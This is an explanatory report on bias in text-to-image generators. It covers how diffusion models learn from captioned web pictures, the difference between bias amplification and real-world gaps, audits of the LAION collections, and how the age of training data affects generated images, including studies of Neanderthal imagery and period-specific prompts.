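# Bias amplification in image generators trained on older data, and audits as a remedy

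## How image generators learn from captioned pictures, and what bias amplification means

An image generator, or text-to-image model, makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's GPT Image. Developers train these neural networks on hundreds of millions or even billions of pictures, each with a caption. Much of this material comes from the web, where the caption is often whatever text the page's author attached to the picture.

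Some groups appear too often in generated images, others hardly at all, and many only in stock roles. A common explanation is that the models learned from old, biased pictures and then made the bias worse. This explanation combines three claims: that the generated images are skewed, that the generator made them more skewed than its training pictures (bias amplification), and that the training pictures are skewed because they are old. Counting the men and women in generated images can show that the images are skewed, but not why.

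### How a generator turns noise into a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, the software gives the trained network pure noise, subtracts a little of the estimated noise, and repeats the process on the result until a clean picture remains. The network uses only its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and does not look anything up in its training collection.

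Stable Diffusion and many later models follow the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Working on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so an encoder first shrinks each picture to a small grid of numbers, and a decoder later turns grids back into pixels. The image network does all its learning on the grids. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open collection of training pictures, uses a test model that turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 cells.

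Words enter through the text encoder, which turns the caption into another set of numbers. Stable Diffusion's early versions used the encoder of CLIP, a model that had itself learned to match pictures with text. The image network receives these numbers along with the noisy grid, so its estimate depends on both. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

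L = E [ ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) ‖² ]

Here z_t is the compressed picture with noise added, t indicates how much noise, y is the caption, τ(y) is the encoder's numerical version of the caption, ε is the noise the software added, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise. E is the average over all pictures, captions and amounts of noise. Many newer models use a variant called flow matching, which changes what the network predicts but still trains it on captioned pictures with a squared error.

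The network reduces its error by learning any regularities in the captioned pictures, and the formula has no term for fairness or for the world outside the collection. At high noise levels, the picture has almost vanished and the caption is the best clue left. If most pictures captioned "engineer" show men in hard hats, an estimate that leans towards a man in a hard hat will have a smaller error on average. In the ideal case, the network produces images for a caption in the same proportions as the training pictures with that caption.

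Real systems depart from that ideal, partly because of a technique called guidance. Following standard practice, the MONET team replaced the caption with empty text 10% of the time in training, so the network also learned to remove noise without a description. When generating an image, the software computes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. This makes images follow the prompt more closely but also makes them somewhat less varied.

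*Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes how a current image generator was built. The team trained it on about 800 million pictures. They considered captions from the web too short, too vague and sometimes wrong, so they had GPT-4.1, a language model that can also process images, write a new caption of about 109 words for each picture. They used a ready-made compression stage and text encoder (another language model, GPT-OSS), kept both unchanged, and trained only the image network. They then used reinforcement learning to reward images with fewer visible flaws and better composition. Before the generator runs, a separate language model, the "reasoner", rewrites a user's vague request into a long prompt, which the team describes as standard practice in modern systems.

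Any of these parts can introduce its own skew, and each has its own date. A caption written in 2026 may describe a photograph from 2012, and a frozen text encoder keeps the associations it had when its training ended. The order of the training steps also varies. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) presents a model that first learns from pictures alone and gets captions only during fine-tuning.

### What a short prompt leaves open

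The prompt "a photo of an engineer" names only a job and a medium, but the picture has to show a particular person, with an apparent gender, age and skin tone, as well as clothes and a setting. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, call such prompts underspecified. Training captions are often more detailed, and one of their examples describes a smiling young female mechanic working on a car in a repair shop. When the prompt is short, the remaining details come from the network's learned associations and the random noise it starts from. Different noise produces a different engineer, so the skew shows only when many images are counted.

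Gupta and Brown (2026) made such a tally in *Newer Is Not Fairer* for 20 occupations and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They used five gender-neutral phrasings, such as "a photo of a {occupation}", and 20 draws of noise for each, which gave 100 images per occupation and version. In every version, the software used to label the images classified 96 or 97 of the 100 engineers as male. These labels record perceived gender, judged from appearance, and can be wrong. One author checked 50 images by hand and agreed with 48 of the labels, an error rate too low to turn an even split into 96 images labelled male.

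The wording of a prompt affects how often the image shows a man, even when the prompt doesn't mention gender. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that 73.9% of 134 Midjourney images, covering 67 occupations, showed a man. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described what the person does. Each occupation had only one image per phrasing, so the figures describe the set as a whole and are weak evidence about any single job.

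Gender is the easiest of these attributes to count, but race can be counted too. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, gave Stable Diffusion XL the prompt "a photo of a person" 10,000 times. Their classifier labelled 65% of the people as male, 47% as White, 33% as Black, 5% as Indian and 3% as Asian. Clothes, props and backgrounds also carry associations, which a count of gender alone would miss. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), one participant said he expected to see a man in a large white coat and huge glasses, holding a laptop or notebook.

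### Bias amplification and the terms around it

Representation bias means that some groups appear in the images more or less often than in a stated baseline. The measured bias depends on that baseline. If 65% of the people pictured are men, men are overrepresented relative to an even split but not relative to a workforce that is 65% male.

Stereotyping means tying a group to roles, traits or settings that the prompt did not ask for. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), cites the prompt "a person stealing", for which a generator produced people with dark skin. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* similarly distinguishes who appears in generated images from how they appear. A generator could show groups in the right proportions and still stereotype them, for instance if half its engineers were women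 and all of those women were young and smiling.

Bias amplification means that generated images are more skewed than the training pictures for the same concept. The real-world gap is the difference between the generated images and population or workforce figures. Writers often confuse the two. Gupta and Brown's "amplification gap", for example, is the share of women in the images minus their share in US labour statistics, which makes it a real-world gap. It is very large for scientists, since women are 48% of that workforce category and between 1% and 18% of the images. But the calculation does not include the training pictures, so it cannot show that the model amplified their bias.

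For example, in the comparison by Seshadri and colleagues, women made up 10% of the engineers that Stable Diffusion generated. Gupta and Brown use a figure of 16% for women's share of engineers in the US workforce. The share of women in the training pictures of engineers depends on which captions the researchers count.

| Baseline for "engineer" | Women in the baseline | Generator's 10% against it |
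|---|---|---|
| Training pictures whose captions contain no gender word | 10% | No difference, so no amplification |
| US workforce | 16% | 6 points lower: a real-world gap |
| All training pictures with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | 15 points lower: apparent amplification |
| Equal shares of women and men | 50% | 40 points lower |

The prompt doesn't mention gender, so the fairest comparison is with pictures whose captions don't either. The generator showed exactly the same share of women as those pictures, which was still lower than the share in the workforce. The 25% figure is higher because captions that do mention gender accompany pictures of women much more often (40%). Smith and colleagues cite the fall from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, and they attribute amplification in general to the image network. The breakdown by caption suggests that, for engineers at least,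 most of the apparent effect comes from comparing a prompt that doesn't mention gender with captions that sometimes do. The full set of engineer pictures also contained a larger share of women than the US profession does, which counts against the assumption that web pictures must lag behind the world, though the comparison is loose because a web collection is not confined to one country.

The results for Stable Diffusion also vary between studies. Gupta and Brown's tally implies 3% or 4% women for the same job, rather than 10%. They used different prompts and labelling software, and they kept every image, whereas Seshadri and colleagues dropped those in which the gender was hard to tell.

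In a data audit, auditors systematically examine the training pictures and captions. In an output audit, they do the same for the images that a generator produces for a fixed set of prompts. In a stakeholder review, people whom the images depict or affect examine outputs or plans. Researchers need findings about both the data and the outputs to detect amplification. Outsiders could get both for Stable Diffusion because it learned from LAION, a family of public collections of links to captioned web pictures.

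### What skewed pictures do to viewers

How much this matters depends partly on whether such pictures change what people believe. The best-known evidence comes from web search. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) first compared pictures with the workforce, scoring 685 occupations from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The average was 0.08 for the US workforce and 0.15 for the top Google Images results, so the search results leaned further towards men than the jobs did.

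The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative US sample. The 423 participants who finished were each assigned 22 occupations, drawn at random from a set of 54. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture for each occupation. Another searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

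The image group gave more strongly gendered ratings than either of the other groups, by an average of 0.06 on a strength scale from 0 to 1. The text group did not differ from the controls. For some jobs the shift was much larger. The rating for "model" averaged −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures. Participants also took an implicit association test, which infers bias from how fast people sort words into pairs of categories. The image group showed more bias than the controls (P = 0.005), and still did three days later, but the difference from the text group was not significant (P = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute the test's reliability. The explicit ratings are firmer evidence, but only of a short-term effect, because people gave them moments after handling the pictures.

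The experiment successfully repeated an earlier one by the same team, which had no control group. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) later extended the work to age. Online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data contain no systematic age difference between working women and men. Searching for pictures of occupations again strengthened the bias in people's beliefs, and also in their hiring preferences. The studies share some authors, and their experiments tested the effect of searching for pictures online, not of looking at a generator's output.

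*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested whether generated images affect people's judgements, in an experiment with 100 participants. It used Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of whom were White men. Participants saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times before the generated pictures appeared and 100 times afterwards. The generated pictures were shown three at a time for 1.5 seconds. Choices of White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. Among controls, who saw abstract fractal patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task repeated the result. The researchers left open how long the shift lasts.

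AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered survey experiments in which people looked at six generated faces and then estimated a percentage, such as the share of US accountants who are men or of Middle Eastern men who have beards. Compared with seeing no pictures, seeing uniform sets (all men, all bearded) raised the estimates on three of the four questions, with no significant rise for the share of White people in a profession. Mixed sets lowered the estimates on all four. Attributing the pictures to AI rather than to an artist made no difference, so labeling generated images may offer viewers little protection. The researchers counted a lower estimate as less bias, but a lower guess about beards or headscarves is not necessarily more accurate. The uniform sets were also more one-sided than a generator's ordinary output often is.

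The newest experiment concerns looks rather than beliefs about who does which job. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer-service position. Participants who saw some profiles with AI-generated faces among the real candidates advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to interview, while those who saw only real faces advanced 77.4%. The real candidates and their written qualifications were identical in both groups. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers deliberately chose generated faces that people rated as very attractive, and they warn against assuming that every generator's ordinary output would have the same effect.

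## What the scraped training pictures contain

Much of what outsiders know about the pictures behind image generators comes from two LAION collections, LAION-400M and its larger successor, LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from LAION-5B. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the LAION family as the most common open substitute for the unreleased pictures that OpenAI used to train CLIP.

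### From web pages to captioned pictures

Both collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public archive of web pages. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. Software searched the archived pages for pictures with alt-text, the text a page supplies in case a browser cannot display the picture. It downloaded the pictures and removed duplicates, files under 5 kilobytes and pairs with fewer than five characters of text. CLIP then turned each picture and its alt-text into two lists of numbers, and the software dropped every pair whose lists scored below 0.3 for similarity. The team chose this cut-off after looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained, from pages crawled between 2014 and 2021.

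In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used looser CLIP cut-offs for the larger collection, 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. The filter removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions. The team tagged pictures that might be offensive but mostly left them in. They recommended the collection for academic research only and acknowledged that filtering with CLIP introduces CLIP's own biases. None of these steps involved checking which groups of people the pictures showed.

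The captions come from alt-text, which screen-reading software uses to describe pictures to blind users and search engines use to index pages. It was never meant for training, and many sites neglect it or write it to attract search traffic. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular home pages, where 22.1% of images had no alt-text and 10.9% of the rest had filler such as "blank". LAION excludes pictures without alt-text. Even a relevant caption may give little detail. A search of LAION-5B for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset returned one that read "sun snow dog".

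Such captions are especially poor at describing people. When Hong and colleagues searched a similar web collection for words about identity, they had to set aside "black" and "white", which mostly described clothes. A caption also covers the whole picture, so if several people appear, it may be unclear which one a word describes. Anyone who wants to know who is in the collection therefore has to label the pictures rather than rely on the captions.

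### Counting the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, annotated the people in almost the entire collection. They used a download from September 2022, which recovered 90.7% of the image-text pairs because some links had died. An object detector drew about 277 million boxes around what it classified as people. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size the gender labels from software and from humans no longer matched reliably. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures, so a little over a quarter of the downloaded pictures showed someone large enough to label. One person checked 200 pictures and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10%, a box surrounded something other than a person, and in 7.5%, the detector had missed someone.

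The team then trained two classifiers to label the boxes. For gender, three general-purpose models that can process images labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team kept 100,000 of these, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier. For race and ethnicity, the team first searched the captions for countries and other terms associated with seven groups, so that the sample would include enough people from the smaller groups. The three models labelled 7 million of the resulting pictures, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed. This second classifier could also assign the label "unclear".

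About 42% of the boxes in the collection showed men and 35% showed women. The rest were mixed or unclear. Without those, men make up about 55% of the people.

The classifier labelled about 28% of the boxes as White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. It labelled more than half as unclear because the crops had no usable cues. White people therefore make up more than half of the boxes that received a racial label. An audit that drops the unclear cases, or uses software that has to choose a race for every face, will report a much higher White share for the same pictures.

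In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) found a White majority in the larger collection, LAION-5B. They sampled about a million links from a version that LAION released in 2024 after withdrawing the original. Fewer than half still led to a picture. Of the 79,902 faces they could analyse, two standard classifiers labelled 50–60% as White. In both sets of results, people aged 20 to 39 dominated, and women were overrepresented among the younger faces and men among the older ones.

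A newer collection can inherit the same slant. *MONET* audited about 5 million of its pictures and found mostly European and North American settings, which it attributes largely to the older sources it drew on.

### Crime words in the captions

Overall shares say nothing about the company in which a group appears. Girrbach and colleagues therefore collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest". They left out pictures with unclear or mixed labels and calculated a relative change for each group:

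relative change = (share among crime-captioned pictures ÷ share in the whole collection) − 1

| Perceived group | Relative change | Share compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 1.57 times |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.06 times |
| Black | +51% | 1.51 times |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.20 times |
| Latino | +19% | 1.19 times |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.13 times |
| White | −22% | 0.78 times |
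| East Asian | −22% | 0.78 times |

A change of +206% means that the group's share roughly triples. If Middle Eastern people made up 2% of the collection, for example, they would make up about 6% of the pictures with crime words in their captions. White people could still be the largest group in those pictures, and only a tiny fraction of the pictures of Middle Eastern people might have such a caption.

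The count also doesn't establish that a caption presents the person shown as a criminal. The word list includes "prosecution", "corruption" and "battery", and a judge, a victim or a police officer counts the same as a suspect. The team did not compare the results with crime statistics, so the figures don't show how far the captions depart from actual crime. They do describe the material available to a model trained on these pairs, since it receives the word and the face together regardless of why they were paired.

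The tone of the captions shows a similar pattern. Excluding captions that a sentiment program scored as neutral, 40% of those accompanying pictures of Middle Eastern people were negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Two people labelled 648 of the pictures so that the team could compare their answers with the classifier's. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For race and ethnicity, the average kappa between a person and the classifier was 0.638, compared with 0.654 between the two people.

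The classifier thus agreed with a person almost as often as a second person did. This is a good result for the software, but it also shows a limit of this kind of audit. If two careful people often disagree about a face, there is no agreed answer to test a better classifier against. The disagreements were concentrated among White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and between East and Southeast Asian people. Only the people in the pictures could say how they identify, and web collections don't record that. The gender labels have a similar limit because the scheme had no category for non-binary people, although the classifier and the annotators never confused men with women.

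With this much uncertainty, the gap between +13% for South Asian people and +20% for Southeast Asian people is too small to interpret. The figure for Middle Eastern people is far larger and could still hold, and purely random labelling errors would tend to shrink it. Errors that depend on the setting are more worrying. The race classifier was trained on pictures found through regional terms in their captions, so it may treat clothing or surroundings as evidence of ethnicity. If it labelled men in conflict zones as Middle Eastern because of their surroundings, it would exaggerate the association with crime words. The check on 648 pictures was too small to rule this out.

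The choice of classifier also affects the gender results. In the LAION-5B sample, one classifier put the share of men at 57–61% and another put it at more than 70% for the same faces. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues calculate a sampling error of about half a percentage point, which is far smaller than the gap between the classifiers. The finding that men outnumber women is safer than either estimate of their share, because both classifiers produced it.

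### Earlier audits and the effect of size

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe published the first audit of LAION-400M, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), within weeks of the collection's release. They typed ordinary words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina" into its search page and got pictures from pornographic websites. The search tool might have been at fault, so they also counted captions. Of 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34% had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or the web address. The figure for "Latina" was 28%.

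The researchers acknowledged that the word list was crude. "Hot" has innocent meanings, and a simple text match may also find it inside "photo". LAION's own automatic tag marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" entries as unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the tag was unreliable, but false matches could explain part of the gap. The percentages are best read as rough evidence of a serious problem that was already visible in the search results.

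*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) used language software to rate 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of the larger LAION-5B. The share rated as hateful, targeted or aggressive was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-5B, or about 30 and 34 captions in every 10,000. The paper's headline figure, a 12% relative increase, is cautious because it compares the top of LAION-400M's margin of error with the bottom of LAION-5B's. The increase is statistically solid but small, and size alone may not explain it. LAION had also lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28, which the paper lists as a possible cause, and the larger crawl may have reached worse parts of the web.

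*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, a 2023 preprint, compared models trained on the two collections and concluded that racist labelling, particularly of Black men, got worse with more data. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, by Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), reported mixed results from a broader test. In that test, 14 CLIP models had to choose among eight labels, including "human being", "gorilla" and "criminal", for each of 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts.

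In the larger models, moving from 400 million to 2 billion training pairs raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it fell by 20% and 47%, respectively. More data also made the models less likely to choose an animal label and more likely to choose "human being". Seven of the eight labels were offensive, so the test cannot show how often a model would call someone a criminal if it had a fair range of choices. The test is also only indirect evidence about image generators, since these models only matched labels to pictures.

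### What the makers of closed generators disclose

Nobody outside the companies can repeat these audits for Midjourney or OpenAI's image generator. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, California's AB 2013 now requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data's sources, the approximate number of data points and the types of data, and to disclose whether they used synthetic material. Mondaq, a legal news service, notes that the law sets no specific penalty for failing to comply.

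Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) lists pictures crawled from the public web, data from other companies and from users, and synthetic data. It reports billions of items, with collection ongoing since 2022. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems, with collection since about 2018, and has no separate account of its image generator. Neither document names any dataset or gives figures on the people pictured. A summary OpenAI published under EU rules for GPT-5.2, a language model, reports more than a billion training pictures but does not cover the image generator.

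The LAION results can therefore suggest what to look for in a closed generator's data, but they can't be used as figures for that data. Some of the results may also apply better than others to generators trained on machine-written captions, such as Lens. Girrbach and colleagues had a model write a new description of every person they labelled, and found that the descriptions contained few crime-related words and were positive in tone overall. New captions like these could weaken the link between certain faces and words like "terrorist", but they wouldn't change the proportions of men, women and racial groups in the pictures. They can also introduce new errors. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) offers software for auditing rewritten captions, and several of its checks need only the text, so a company could run them without releasing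 any pictures.

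## How the age of training material shapes new images

People often attribute the stereotypes in generated images to old training pictures. In Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, Ria Kalluri, who studies the ethics of AI at Stanford University, says of image generators, "They're built on the past." In the same article, the media scholar Roland Meyer says OpenAI's DALL-E tends to produce a strange version of 1950s suburbia. Kalluri's remark is true in the sense that a generator can only learn from pictures that already exist, but it doesn't show how old those pictures are or how much of the skew newer ones would remove.

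### How old material gets into a new generator

A web crawl picks up whatever is online at the time, including pictures posted years earlier. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) studied DataComp's CommonPool, a collection of 12.7 billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, and dated each picture and caption by the first Common Crawl release that included them. The collection runs to 2022, but their yearly counts imply that about 57% of the pairs were online by the end of 2019, and about a quarter by the end of 2017. The pictures themselves can be much older, because the releases only go back to 2014 and a family photograph taken in 1955 but posted in 2019 is dated 2019.

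Filtering can make a collection even older. Garg and colleagues compared a basic filter, which checks language, caption length and picture size, with a stricter one that uses CLIP scores and similarity to ImageNet, a picture collection from 2009. The stricter filter kept relatively more of the older picture-caption pairs, while the basic one did not. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Models trained on the strictly filtered pairs did 6% better on standard tests but over 5% worse at matching pictures and captions from across the years. A developer who picks a filter by standard test scores could therefore end up with older data without noticing. LAION's makers also filtered with CLIP, so their collections may also skew older.

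A collection also ages after its release. LAION-5B stops in 2022, and people still use generators that learned from it. *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) scored the popularity of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, by combining likes with the past month's downloads. Stable Diffusion 1.4, from August 2022, scored 10.8, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from October 2024, scored 9.2. Likes build up over time, which favours the older model, but it was clearly still in use. Hobbyists also adapt old models to new styles, and the adapted versions start from what the original learned.

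Text encoders can be a separate source of older training data, because developers often reuse them unchanged. OpenAI trained CLIP on image-text pairs dating up to 2020. Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1, both released in 2024, combine CLIP with T5, a text-only language model that Google introduced in 2019. Lens shows that some newer designs use recent language models instead.

| Material | Dates covered | Example of use |
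|---|---|---|
| YFCC, captioned Flickr pictures | Uploads up to 2014 | OpenAI selected 15 million for its work on CLIP |
| CLIP's training pairs | Up to 2020 | Text encoder in early Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 |
| LAION-400M | Pages crawled 2014–2021 | Early latent diffusion models |
| LAION-5B | Up to 2022 | Early Stable Diffusion versions |
| DataComp's CommonPool | Pages crawled 2014–2022 | Newer models of the CLIP type |

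The effect of an old encoder depends on the subject. Garg and colleagues tested how well models matched pictures with captions from 2021 and 2022, and found that OpenAI's CLIP scored about 8% lower in accuracy than models trained on newer data. The gap was widest for captions that mentioned COVID-19. Pictures of masks had changed from masquerade masks to surgical ones. The gap was only about 1% for everyday objects, and almost zero for pictures from Flickr. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether CLIP's associations between jobs and gender are out of date too.

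The training material behind current commercial generators is hard to date. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of AB 2013, developers must publish the period in which they collected their data and when they first used it. The collection period shows when a company downloaded a picture but not when someone took it. Midjourney lists removing duplicates and low-quality pictures among its processing steps, but not selecting by date. Removing low-quality pictures might favour newer ones, since Garg and colleagues noticed that picture quality improved over the years.

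Copyright and paywalls may also make older sources easier to obtain than newer ones. For *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) searched the journal archive JSTOR for works on Neanderthals and could download only 378 in full. Most dated from 1927 or earlier, at least partly because US copyright on works that old had expired. The two archaeologists expect AI models to show the same bias towards older work. However, they measured what researchers can download, which may differ from what companies use, and they note that large companies have misused copyrighted work. The process that produced LAION included no copyright check. Copyright therefore probably matters less for web pictures than for journal articles, although paywalls can still keep crawlers out.

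### How much of a gap age can explain

An invented example shows how to separate the effect of age from other causes. Suppose women's share of a job rises from 20% to 35%, and half the training pictures date from each period. Suppose also that the pictures show the workforce accurately in both periods. If *w* is the fraction of pictures from the earlier period, the share of women in the training data is:

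share in data = 20% × w + 35% × (1 − w)

If half the training pictures come from each period, 27.5% of them show women. A generator that reproduces its data perfectly would show the same share, 7.5 points below today's 35%. The age of the data explains those 7.5 points. If the generator actually shows 10% women, the gap is 25 points, and the other 17.5 points must have another cause.

| Pictures from the earlier period | Women in the data | Points explained by age | Points left to explain if the output is 10% |
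|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0 | 25 |
| Half | 27.5% | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| All | 20% | 15 | 10 |

No mixture of the two periods gets down to 10%. In reality, the older pictures may have shown fewer women than did the job, for instance because photographers preferred to portray men. Newer pictures would then help only if photographers had changed their habits. To do this calculation for a real job, researchers would need to count the women in training pictures from each year.

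### Dating generated pictures of Neanderthals

Magnani and Clindaniel tried to determine how old the ideas in generated images are. Neanderthals suit this purpose because scholars' views of them have changed so much. Nineteenth-century writers described them as crude and ape-like. From the 1950s on, researchers increasingly revised that view, and later work has covered Neanderthals' tools, hunting and use of medicinal plants.

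Two researchers asked DALL-E 3 for digital art of a day in the life of a Neanderthal. They used two prompts, one of which specified that the art should be based on expert knowledge. DALL-E 3 normally rewrites prompts before making a picture, so they ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to rewrite it. They generated 100 images in each of the four conditions. They also had GPT-3.5, a language model, write 100 paragraphs for each of two similar prompts.

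For comparison, they collected 2,063 abstracts of scholarly works on Neanderthals, published between 1923 and 2023. CLIP turned every image, paragraph and abstract into a list of 512 numbers, so that they could calculate how far apart any two were. They then estimated the "age" of each kind of generated content in three steps:

1. For each year with abstracts, they averaged the distances between the generated content and that year's abstracts.
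2. They picked the 20 years with the smallest average distance, which was a quarter of all the years that had abstracts.
3. They averaged those 20 years.

For the plain prompt, the images were dated to 1985.55 with rewriting and 1987.4 without it. GPT-3.5's paragraphs were dated to the early 1960s. The rewritten prompts were dated to the early 1970s, which the researchers suggest is why rewriting made the images' dates slightly earlier.

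The researchers also examined the most typical image from each condition. Most showed slightly stooped figures covered in hair, with heavier brows and lower skulls than real Neanderthals had. Muscular males dominated all four images, and only one included a child. The researchers thought these bodies were closer to early twentieth-century drawings than to current science. The objects, by contrast, were too modern. Some images contained thatched roofs, ladders, glass or metal, which appeared tens of thousands of years after the Neanderthals.

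The calculated dates are much weaker evidence than the visual review. If 20 years are a quarter of the total, there were abstracts for about 80 years. An image that was no closer to one period than to another would get 20 roughly random years, whose average would tend towards the average of all 80. That average is 1983.5 if the 80 years are the most recent ones, and about 1973 if they are spread evenly over the century. Chance would typically move the result four or five years either way, so this method could produce results like 1985.55 and 1987.4 for images with no particular date. The early 1960s result for the paragraphs is harder to explain by chance.

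The averaging also means that no image can score above 2013.5, the average for an image closest to the years 2004 to 2023. And an average of 1986 does not necessarily mean that an image resembles the scholarship of 1986, since ten years around 1970 and ten around 2002 would give the same result.

The study also had no control picture, such as a recent museum reconstruction made with expert advice. Many recent abstracts are about ancient DNA, and CLIP may find little similarity between them and an accurate painting of a hunt. If the method also dated an expert's painting to the 1980s, it would be measuring the picture's subject rather than the age of its ideas. As a partial check, Magnani and Clindaniel report that their dates for the images are earlier than those of at least three quarters of the papers in the matching thematic group. But their dates are averages that count every year equally,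 while the group probably contains many more papers from recent decades, so the comparison makes the images look older.

Even a reliable date wouldn't show that the training pictures were old. OpenAI does not disclose them, and the researchers did not test the link. A stooped caveman drawn for a cartoon in 2022 repeats an old idea, and a developer who removed every picture from before 2000 would still keep the cartoon. The models are also dated, because OpenAI has released newer image generators since the researchers published their code in May 2024.

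### Prompts that name a period

If a generator mixes up periods, people may get dated pictures even when they ask for something current. *TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) tested whether generators get the period right, using 7,940 prompts about landscapes, animals, buildings, maps and artworks at particular times, such as the Berlin Wall on a date in 1983. Two people rated images from five generators for a sample of 500 prompts. No generator got the time right in more than 75% of cases in any category, and for historical maps the figure was as low as 15%.

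Newer models were no better at this. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, had the highest average, 46%. FLUX.1-dev came second with 38%, although it had the best image quality, with no visible flaws in 87% of its images. If the sample was split evenly, each generator had only about 100 images, so the order of the top two could easily be chance. Holtermann and colleagues left out people to avoid mixing questions of time with questions of stereotyping. Some of the errors, such as getting the age of an alpaca wrong, have nothing to do with old training data.

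They also checked whether CLIP's similarity score for an image and its prompt agreed with human ratings of whether the image showed the right period, and found a correlation of −0.03, effectively zero. This is relevant to the Neanderthal study because Magnani and Clindaniel also relied on CLIP to pick up signs of a period, though they used it differently, to compare images with thousands of abstracts.

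*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) used prompts that did include people. The researchers combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods, as in "a person listening to music in the 18th century", and generated ten images per combination with each of three generators, 30,000 in total. A classifier then sorted the images by visual style, which the prompts had not mentioned. The table gives the most common style and its share of the images.

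| Period in the prompt | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 Schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Engraving, 93% | Painting, 86% | Painting, 88% |
| 19th century | Engraving, 61% | Painting, 64% | Painting, 58% |
| 1930s | Black and white, 73% | Black and white, 79% | Black and white, 77% |
| 1990s | Illustration, 50% | Photograph, 96% | Photograph, 95% |
| 21st century | Illustration, 83% | Photograph, 94% | Photograph, 84% |

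Most pictures that survive from the 1930s are black and white, and the generators reproduce that look for the decade. Asking Stable Diffusion XL for photorealism only reduced the share of engravings for the 17th century from 93% to 83%. But these prompts named the period, so the results don't show that old pictures dominate when someone simply asks for an engineer. The switch to colour photographs for recent decades also suggests that two of the three generators can roughly match a scene to its period.

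Newer training images can also lead generators to put modern objects in historical scenes. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had a language model suggest likely anachronisms for each prompt, and a panel of three models voted on whether each image contained them. The panel's votes agreed with human judgements 75% of the time. It flagged 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's 19th-century images and 25% of its 1930s images, including one with a laptop in the 1930s. Prompts for an activity such as listening to music apparently produced images with headphones, whatever the century.

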